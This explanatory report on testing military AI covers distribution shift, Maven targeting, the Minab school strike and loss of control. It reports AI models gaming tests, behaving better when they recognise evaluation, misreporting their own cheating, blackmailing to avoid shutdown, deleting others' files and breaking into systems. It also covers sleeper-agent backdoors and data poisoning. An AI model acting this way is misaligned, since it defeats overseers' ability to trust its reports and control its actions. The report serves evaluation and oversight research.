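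NSPM-11 adopts this position. It requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on unless the government approves. The rule also helps testing, because a supplier who quietly changed a model would undermine the evidence from earlier trials.

But "any lawful use" settles only who decides how the model is used. A model can still fail one time in 20 in a lawful use. If the supplier may not set limits on grounds of reliability, the Pentagon has to find those limits itself, and it has no mature operational test procedure for doing so with generative models. A sensible contract would at least require the supplier to share its test results and the model's known weaknesses, whoever makes the final decision.

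NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to exceptions of up to a year. The clause does not punish a supplier for telling a customer that a model is unreliable, which is different from refusing to supply it. A supplier with a large contract at stake may still hesitate to put such a warning in writing.

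## Why an AI system can pass its tests and fail in use

Even a supplier that disclosed every weakness it knew of could not list all the conditions in which its model will fail. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that engineers cannot predict a neural network's behaviour by inspecting its code, so they have to infer it from tests. That inference can go wrong in at least five ways, and running more tests under the same conditions does little to prevent any of them.

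### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Engineers usually test a network on data much like the data they trained it on. Combat data may look different, a problem called distribution shift. For example, the drone's target-recognition tool might find 98 per cent of armoured vehicles in the open, 85 per cent of those in dust and 40 per cent of those under camouflage nets. If 80 per cent of the vehicles in the test photographs stand in the open, 15 per cent in dust and 5 per cent under nets, the tool scores 93 per cent overall. At the front, enemy crews may notice that vehicles under nets survive more often, and use nets more. If 60 per cent of vehicles are then under nets, with the rest split evenly between dust and open ground, the same tool finds only 61 per cent of all the vehicles.

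Weather also changes the mix of conditions, but an enemy looks for the network's weak points, so an average score will tend to overstate how well the tool will perform. If testers report the three figures separately, a commander can recalculate the average for a new mix, but nobody can do that for a condition missing from the test, such as a newly invented enemy decoy. CNAS expects new conditions to be especially common in war. Patriot crews faced one in 1991, when Iraqi missiles broke up as they descended.

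AI agents widen the gap between test results and performance in use, even when no enemy interferes. An agent is a model with memory and software tools that carries out a task in many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents. For instance, testers assume they can specify a system's inputs, but an agent chooses which sources to consult. They also assume the system stays the same between updates, but an agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions may behave differently a week later.

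Errors can also build up along the chain, because each output becomes the next input. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, it completes a 20-step chain correctly only 82 per cent of the time. Richard and colleagues conclude that the test record can meet every procedural requirement and still not justify a broad claim about behaviour in the field. They think narrower claims, such as claims about a mission with firm boundaries, will be possible once the methods for supporting them mature.

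### The arm in front of the camera

The route planner that kept circling burnt-out wrecks was reward hacking, also called specification gaming. CNAS recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp an object, based on whether people watching through a camera judged that it had succeeded. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

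A second camera at a different angle could have exposed the robot's trick in one trial, while a thousand more trials through the first camera would have made everyone more confident in a robot that could not do its job. The final test therefore has to measure success differently from the score used in training. This is harder for written work. If engineers train an AI system to write intelligence reports using analysts' ratings, it may learn to produce reports that look rigorous, and testers who ask other analysts for ratings are repeating the measure used in training. CNAS adds that making a system more capable usually helps if its only problem is weak performance, but can make it worse if it has the wrong objective.

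Software tests show the same problem on a larger scale. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 Max tried to repair software. The auditing model classified 63 per cent of the successful repairs as cases where the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination" when the agent uses information it would not have in the setting the test imitates. Looking up an answer may be sensible in an office, but the score would overstate how much the agent could help a military unit whose new jammer has just failed, because there would be no published fix to find.

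### Running past the coin

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the scoring is correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In CNAS's example, an agent learned to cross obstacle courses to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end instead of to the coin. Throughout training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, so the rewards had not favoured the intended goal.

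The agent would have earned full marks on any test with the coin in its usual place. Testers can expose the fault only by separating the two goals, and to do that they must first suspect that the agent has confused them. This is easy with a coin but much harder with a planning tool trained in exercises where the quickest way to win a battle never risked widening the war.

Image classifiers have a similar fault. Rogero describes a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks learned to identify scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, but it fits better here because the networks picked up a cue that happened to accompany the disease, and the labels were not the problem. The drone's recogniser could likewise use sand as a cue if most of its training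 photographs of tanks came from one sandy proving ground. Testing it on held-back photographs from the same ground would not reveal the mistake.

### Behaving well for the examiner

Unlike the robot arm and the coin agent, large language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing and can recognise that they might be in a test. This evaluation awareness can change what they do, and it can grow quickly from one version to the next, as it did in 2025. In some of Anthropic's tests for misalignment, according to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

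Anthropic also examined whether recognising a test affects how a model behaves. When researchers suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5's internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model became more prone to misaligned behaviour, so at least some of its good conduct had depended on that recognition. In early 2026, Rogero reports, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking a web-research test called BrowseComp and looked for the benchmark's answers. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and 16 failures.

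Later evidence is harder to interpret. The safety group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning them, since a model need not write down everything that influences it. CNAS warns that if the Pentagon rejected every model whose written reasoning mentioned deception, developers would have a reason to train models not to mention it, and the deception might remain.

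Somebody could also plant such behaviour on purpose. Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. This shows that a fault in a model can stay hidden from its testers, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces models like these.

### What a general benchmark leaves out

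When military units are due to receive a new model within 30 days of its release, the first results available are its scores on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of puzzles, exam questions and programming tasks. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that these scores cannot justify using a model for command, intelligence or target acquisition. They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, not vehicles in general.

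Safety engineers also set a maximum failure rate for each function before they test it. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a common four-level scale based on how often a safety function fails when it is needed. The least demanding level allows failure in 1 to 10 per cent of cases, and the most demanding in no more than 0.01 per cent. Engineers cannot place a benchmark score of 90 per cent on this scale, because the score does not show which function failed or how much harm the failure would have done. For example, a model might get 90 of 100 questions right and miss all ten that involve map coordinates.

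Benchmarks are still useful for screening, since a model that cannot follow written instructions in an office test is unlikely to follow them at a headquarters. A poor score can justify rejecting a model, but a model that scores well still needs mission-specific tests.

Even the general scores can be very uncertain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR trusts its method.

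### How often models cheated in 2026

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same standard agent software. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) cites METR's finding that at least one in six apparent successes by leading models on its hardest tasks involved cheating. METR relies on developers for access, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post about Sol. Companies could also withdraw from the wider pilot study in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* without a public announcement. These arrangements would more likely keep bad results from being published than lead to false reports of cheating.

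The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, in which a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. The term does not imply intent to deceive. No one prompted the models to cheat. A second AI model read the full record of each run and flagged violations. It may have missed some, so the measured rates of cheating are lower bounds.

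All five models tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Sol followed at 12.6 per cent, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8 per cent. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, they did not reliably report the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss it either. An officer therefore learns little by asking an AI tool whether it followed the rules.

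Gray Swan, a security company, tests agents on ordinary tasks instead of hacking. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 software environments, and testers repeated each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8 per cent. That gap is far too wide to be chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8, so small differences among the lowest rates mean little.

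The tests use different tasks and definitions, so METR's figures are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's. The ranking of models can also differ between evaluators. Sol had the highest cheating rate in METR's tests but was roughly level with GPT-5.4 in AISI's. Cheating seems to depend on the combination of model and task, and none of these evaluators used a military task. A military buyer can conclude that the choice of model makes a large difference, but would have to measure the cheating rate on the intended mission.

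Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, models cheated in 80 per cent of runs on one task. The rate was still 80 per cent when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when it included an instruction to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

### Adding another test that looks like a test

Evaluation awareness can make every stage in the series model of testing miss the same defects. For example, a model might have 100 defects in its behaviour, 80 of which disappear whenever it recognises a test. If a recognisable stage catches 70 per cent of the other 20, 86 defects remain. Two more stages like it still leave between 80 and 81, because they can detect only six of those 86. If the second stage is instead one that the model cannot distinguish from real use, and it catches 70 per cent of all remaining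 defects, only about 26 escape.

The 80 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a military system. The arithmetic mainly shows why officials should not count recognisable tests as independent evidence. If three agencies give a model similar written scenarios, the second and third may add very little to what the first found, even if each does its work well.

Tests that a model cannot recognise are hard to build. CNAS suggests realistic copies of military networks and working conditions, and testers could also replay records from actual use. CNAS also recommends an exercise in which human experts play the part of a misaligned model. The experts get the access the model would have, such as to email and code, and try to do harm without setting off the safeguards. The result does not depend on the model's behaviour, so a model that behaves well only in tests cannot distort it. But the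 exercise tests only the safeguards, and only against the methods the experts think of.

Testing agents one at a time creates another shared blind spot, because a model could pass every test by itself and behave much worse in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 17 experiments with 20,111 agents showed that cheating spreads. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent did so when that cheat had been accepted. Catching the cheat gave limited protection, because 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

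### Does laboratory misbehaviour carry over?

In 2025 Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics find such scenarios absurd, and Anthropic conceded that so many convenient cues would hardly ever occur together in real use. The blackmail rate is therefore a poor forecast of how often models would do this in practice. The objection is weaker for Gray Swan's results, which come from everyday jobs such as clearing disk space. It is also weaker in war, where an enemy who knows which cues make a model misbehave can arrange for them to occur together.

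Khlaaf and Myers West object more broadly that claims about models undermining safety measures are speculative and detached from empirical evidence, and they fear that such claims distract from ordinary safety engineering. The 2026 measurements do provide some empirical evidence, since they are counts of what models actually did. The concern about distraction still stands, because a cheating rate from an office task cannot replace a hazard analysis of a particular weapon.

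Misbehaviour has also been milder in everyday use than in experiments. CNAS accepted this in March 2026, four months before OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had broken into another company's systems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 79 per cent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that worked, so the collection cannot show how common misbehaviour is. Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce in which nearly 2 per cent of real coding sessions contained severe cheating, such as flagrantly overstating success or weakening the checks on the agent's work. Most of this harm was probably reversible because programmers can restore a deleted file, but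 the same rate of cheating would be much more serious in a tool that recommends targets.

Cheating rates have fallen in some newer models, which is the best reason for optimism. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, and the newer Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. Developers can therefore probably reduce cheating further, but changes in training could also make the next release worse.

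The Decoder reports that METR took some comfort from how openly Sol cheated, because this suggested that testers would notice worse behaviour too. If later models appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. This worry is reasonable, but taken too far it would make every result bad news. Records of what agents did, such as which files they deleted, can help to show whether a model has improved or is hiding its behaviour, since a model can more easily leave a plan out of its written reasoning than restore a missing file. Even if the 0.8 per cent cheating rate is exactly right and carries over to military work, agents that perform 1,000 tasks a day would cheat about eight times a day.

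### Which of these problems a target recogniser has

The drone's recogniser is a narrow vision network that cannot scheme, because it has no concept of a test or of a plan it could hide. It can still fail in combat after passing its tests, for simpler reasons.

| Problem | The drone's target recogniser | A general-purpose model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Yes, through dust, snow, nets and decoys | Yes, and an agent also selects its own inputs |
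| Specification gaming | Only in training, if the labels or scoring are flawed | Yes, including tampering with the test |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes, for example by learning the background instead of the tank | Yes |
| Evaluation awareness | No | Yes |
| Misleading general benchmarks | Less often, because testers can use pictures of the actual targets | Yes |

An enemy could produce something similar to evaluation awareness in an image-recognition network by poisoning its training photographs. The network might then work normally until a vehicle carried a certain painted mark, which nobody would have reason to include in a test. The enemy would have hidden this flaw, and testers would have to look for it by checking where the photographs came from.

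The remedy for the recogniser is mostly more varied testing, in new places and seasons and with people trying to fool it. This is slow and expensive, but testers know how to do it. But if engineers add a general-purpose model at the ground station to decide which of the recogniser's detections the soldier sees, the soldier depends on a system with every problem in both columns. A good test record for the recogniser is no evidence about the model that filters its output.

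## How errors reach targets through operators, tempo and shared models

The soldier who approves the strike is the last check on both programs, but a person can approve a target without being able to notice that it is wrong. Commanders often present human approval as the main safeguard. Admiral Brad Cooper leads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In remarks on the 2026 war with Iran that Democracy Now! broadcast, he promised that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, and said that AI cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds.

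### From a wrong label to an approved target

Suppose the drone's recogniser labels a parked bus as a rocket launcher, with 70 per cent confidence. A second program searches for phone signals near launchers and links a phone to the bus. A third program ranks targets, counts the label and the phone as two sources of evidence, and puts the bus near the top of the list. The officer sees a launcher symbol backed by two sources, although the phone counts as evidence only because of the recogniser's label. The screen no longer shows the 70 per cent figure. Heidy Khlaaf, discussing the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, describes targeting systems as chains of flawed algorithms that feed into one another, and says the people at the end tend to accept the result without corroborating it.

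To catch the mistake, the officer needs enough time, training, knowledge of how the tool fails, and some information that has not passed through the same software. Hurried fielding can take away all of these.

The most obvious thing operators lose is time to check for errors, because militaries usually buy AI tools to work faster. They also have less independent information to check against when one platform replaces several. In a Palantir video described by KTVZ, a local broadcaster, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, praised the company's Maven Smart System for replacing eight or nine systems between which people had moved detections by hand. Copying by hand causes errors too, but a person who has to open a second system may notice that it disagrees with the first. The Pentagon gave up another source of information in 2025, when it ended a programme to reduce civilian harm.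 *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the programme called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack.

Training suffers when the model changes every month or two. An officer who has learned that one version confuses buses with launchers may be watching for the wrong mistake after the update. Operators have to learn about a tool's faults from testers or the supplier, and sometimes neither knows them. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that an Anthropic official worried most that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company also could not see how the military was using the model.

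Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that testing a model alone reveals little about how people use AI under stress, under time pressure and within a chain of command. If officials also skip operational testing, nobody has tested whether operators can catch the model's errors.

### Fourteen minutes a target

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest observed case of AI-assisted targeting. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They used Maven, which grew out of Project Maven and now combines intelligence, target lists and command functions, though it did not necessarily propose all 13,000 targets.

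The number of people who reviewed the targets is not public, so the calculation below assumes 20, a figure taken from an earlier Army unit. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and 20 people, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If each of the 20 reviewers spends 12 hours a day only on reviewing targets, they have a combined 14,400 minutes a day.

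| Workload | Assumed reviewers | Minutes per target for each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in a day | 20 | 14 |
| 1,000 targets in a day, each checked by two people | 20 | 7 |
| 433 targets a day, the average for the first month | 20 | 33 |
| 1,000 targets in a day | 200 | 144 |

In fourteen minutes, a reviewer can compare a photograph with a map, but probably can't find out who has been using a building for the past year. Central Command may well have had far more than 20 reviewers, which would have allowed more time per target. But targets do not arrive evenly. If 300 came in one hour, the ten reviewers on shift would have two minutes for each.

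Planners usually prepare the first day's targets well before a war, and that is also the time to check them. Suppose 400 entries on a list of 1,000 targets carry a warning that the intelligence is old, and rechecking each takes two hours. Twenty analysts working 12-hour days would need a little over three days, and 200 analysts would need four hours. Commanders could therefore start the checks a few days earlier or assign more analysts to them, without slowing the attack.

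Targets found in a hurry after the prepared list runs out are less likely to rest on years-old information, but fewer people have had a chance to question them. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks of any conflict, commanders start demanding new targets and asking how fast staff can generate them. O'Connor reports that in July Cooper told Washington the list for Iran was mostly exhausted.

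A higher tempo increases the number of errors even if accuracy stays the same. If 1 per cent of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, 100 targets a day lead to one wrong strike every five days, and 1,000 a day lead to two wrong strikes daily. If the reviewers handling 1,000 targets are rushed and catch only half of the errors, there are five wrong strikes a day, 25 times as many as at the lower tempo.

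Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, doubts that the extra strikes achieved much. He told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that the time officers get to review a target is "exceedingly small".

### How often cadets followed bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Few experiments have studied it in military personnel. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population.

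In May 2025, researchers surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Those 702 were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

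The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which the picture gave enough information to check the AI's advice. Across all these trials, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

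This is encouraging, and the cadets' training may be part of the reason. But the members of the public had more reason to take advice, because they had scored only 52 per cent in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, while the cadets had scored 77. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though the three years between the surveys could also have contributed to it.

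The task was also much easier to check than most targeting decisions. The cadets could see the aircraft for themselves and had answered before the advice appeared. An officer using a targeting platform will often see the recommendation first and may have no other source to compare it with. The cadets were also volunteers taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and nobody senior was waiting for their answer. The error rate in a headquarters could be much higher.

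The study also found the opposite problem, with both groups rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably too high. The analysis covered 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. This is sensible if what they are told is accurate. But the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board is not required to tell units which tests it has waived, so officers may trust a tool because of tests that never took place.

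Accurate automation can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate tool may still cause fewer errors overall, but the remaining ones are harder for its users to catch.

### The strike on the school at Minab

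On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school, beside a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182. As of September, the US military had not officially accepted responsibility. But sources told Cohen (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) that within a week, the military's own damage reviews had pointed to an American strike.

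The best-supported explanation for the Minab school strike is that the target information was out of date. Sources who described the preliminary findings in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* said Central Command set the coordinates using old information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the platform on which staff developed targets had built-in alerts telling them to recheck old intelligence. Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

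At least one analyst had also raised concerns. In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the Pentagon had ignored these concerns, and why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should be removed (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). Much of this account rests on anonymous sources, but they agree about the old data.

AI's role in the strike is unsettled. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says Pentagon officials maintain that Maven does not select targets by itself and cannot correct outdated entries in the military's main intelligence databases. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, but this is his opinion, not the finding of an inquiry.

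All three accounts could be true. Maven may have recommended the site because a database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and a commander may then have approved it. In that case the software passed on an old human error. No public evidence shows that a model misclassified an image of the school as a military building. Some press reports blame over-reliance on AI, which is plausible but hard to check while the Pentagon's inquiry remains secret. Directive 3000.09 would not have required senior review for Maven, which recommends targets but does not attack them.

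The congressional hearing on 16 September did not settle the cause. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*), but this was a general warning about oversight, and they had no published inquiry to draw on. The investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An official told Cohen that the inquiry replaced that stage and was taking longer because the failures went back years.

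If the reports are right, the system warned its users and they went ahead anyway. Since then, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. That should help with errors nobody had flagged. Blocking a flagged target until a named person has rechecked it would be a stronger remedy for warnings that commanders choose to skip.

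### One update in a hundred units

Maven is in use across the entire department, according to Stanley. A fault in shared software can affect every unit at once, a risk that separate machines do not pose to the same degree.

Suppose 100 units each have a generator with a 1 per cent chance of breaking down on any given day. On average one fails each day, and the chance that more than five fail on the same day is below one in 1,000, so five spares are nearly always enough. Now suppose the units all use one target-recognition model, and each update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault. The average is again one affected unit per update, but a faulty update affects all 100 units at once, and spares that run the same model have the same fault.

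Older weapons have shared faults too. Every Patriot battery with the same software had the clock error in 1991, but the error mattered only after a battery had run continuously for a long time, so the batteries did not all fail together. A model update can spread a fault to many units within a day. An enemy who finds a paint pattern that fools one drone can use it against every other drone running the same model.

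Sharing models or data also weakens review. If headquarters checks the drone's target with a program that uses the same model or database as the drone, agreement between the two systems adds little evidence that the target is correct. At Minab, a second program reading the same outdated entry would have confirmed the target.

During the dispute with Anthropic in March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, feared that military users would come to depend on a single untrustworthy tool, which a rogue developer could poison, according to Defense One. The same concern applies to whatever replaces Anthropic's models, if one model again serves everyone. Using two suppliers would reduce the risk, though by less than it might seem. Two models trained on similar photographs may fail on the same inputs, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended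 to do. How often military models make the same errors is not publicly known.

A shared fault is easier to notice because many units report it at once, and engineers can correct it everywhere with one update. Officials could get much of that benefit at lower risk by sending each update to five of 100 units first and to the rest a week later. A fault that appeared within the week would then affect only five units. However, the other 95 would wait a week for improvements, which could matter if the update corrects a dangerous error. A fault triggered only by a particular enemy decoy might still go unnoticed during that week.

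### Would people make fewer mistakes without AI?

People made deadly targeting errors long before they had AI. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and fired.

AI can also use information that people never get to. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose (2026) that his staff had left a lot of information unused because there were too few analysts. Software could search that material for signs of civilians as well as for targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want targets automatically checked against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing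 any mismatch. Such a check might well have caught the error at Minab, since Kaine writes that public data clearly showed the site was a school.

Whether militaries get this benefit depends on what they ask for. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing procedures can make the same mistakes faster.

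Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. These figures do not establish how often Maven's errors lead to wrong strikes, because current versions may be much better and reviewers reject some of the labels.

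A proper comparison would need records showing, for every strike, whether AI helped choose or check the target, how long people spent on the review, and what they could consult besides the tool. It would also need independent findings on what the weapon hit, at least for a random sample of strikes, because investigating only the notorious ones would miss most errors. Analysts would have to compare similar targets, since a bridge is easier to identify than a moving truck. They would also have to know which recommendations reviewers rejected, to see how often this last check caught errors.

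The United States does not seem to have kept such records consistently. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in its 2025 operations (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Analysts cannot calculate an error rate from that total without the number of strikes, or compare strikes with and without AI unless they know which ones used it.

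They should report the total number of errors alongside the rate. If AI cut the share of wrong strikes from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but allowed ten times as many strikes, five times as many would go wrong. Analysts would need about 2,300 strikes with AI and 2,300 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop in the rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The Iran campaign easily had enough strikes with AI, but there may be few recent strikes without it now that Maven is so widespread.

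An exercise could partly show how Maven affects the number of errors officers approve, without waiting for another war. Testers could take old target files, plant errors in some, such as a school listed as a barracks, and give them to teams of officers working with and without Maven under the same deadline. They could then count how many planted errors each team approved.

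## How a fielded AI system could escape its operators' control

An officer who notices that Maven has recommended a school as a target can reject the recommendation, and headquarters can switch Maven off. Loss of control begins when such remedies no longer work in time. The table describes three grades of loss of control.

| What happens | What the system needs | Seen outside experiments? |
|---|---|---|
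| A weapon acts before anyone can recall it | Authority to act, plus a broken link or too little time | Yes, with simple automated weapons |
| A software agent exceeds its authority until someone shuts it down | Software tools, some network access and the skill to get past restrictions | Yes, when agents in a test broke into a real company |
| A system keeps acting while its operators try to stop it | The same skills, plus somewhere else to run or a way to defeat the off switch | Apparently not, for AI |

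The grades rank harms by how hard they are to interrupt, from easiest to hardest. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls this persistence and measures severity separately, by how many people an event affects and how badly. An event can rate high on one and low on the other. Drones that miss a recall order for four minutes may kill 30 people, while a program hiding on a server for a month may do no harm beyond using electricity.

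### Weapons that nobody can call back

A weapon can escape its operators' control without being intelligent. In 2003 a Patriot launcher fired as soon as its crew made it ready, so the officer in charge had only the missile's flight time in which to stop it. Paul Scharre gives two more examples, both cyber weapons, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). Stuxnet, built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards kept it from doing damage there. NotPetya, a Russian worm aimed at Ukraine in 2017, had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion of damage worldwide. Neither used machine learning, but their makers could not simply switch them off because both copied themselves from machine to machine.

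Stuxnet also had an expiry date, after which it shut itself down. A timer on a drone's warhead works the same way, even when jamming may block a recall order. Engineers still have to decide what the drone does when it loses its link. If it stops attacking, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and if it carries on, nobody can call it back. With a 20-minute timer, the commander accepts up to 20 minutes without control in return for a drone that still works under jamming. If development is rushed, a programmer may make this choice by default, and the commander may first learn of it in combat.

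### Danzig's argument about superiority

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, expects such failures to become more common. In *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018), he accepts that the United States has good reasons to want better technology than its rivals, but argues that superiority is not the same as security. Superior weapons deter deliberate attacks but not accidents, because nobody decides to have an accident.

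Danzig expects accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage because the new technologies are complex, hard to understand from outside, and able to affect one another in unfamiliar ways. Rivals soon acquire the same technologies, often with lower standards and less money for safety. The number of possible interactions then grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, and 20 form 190. Danzig concludes that the pursuit of superiority will increase the risk, and that on a number of occasions the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates".

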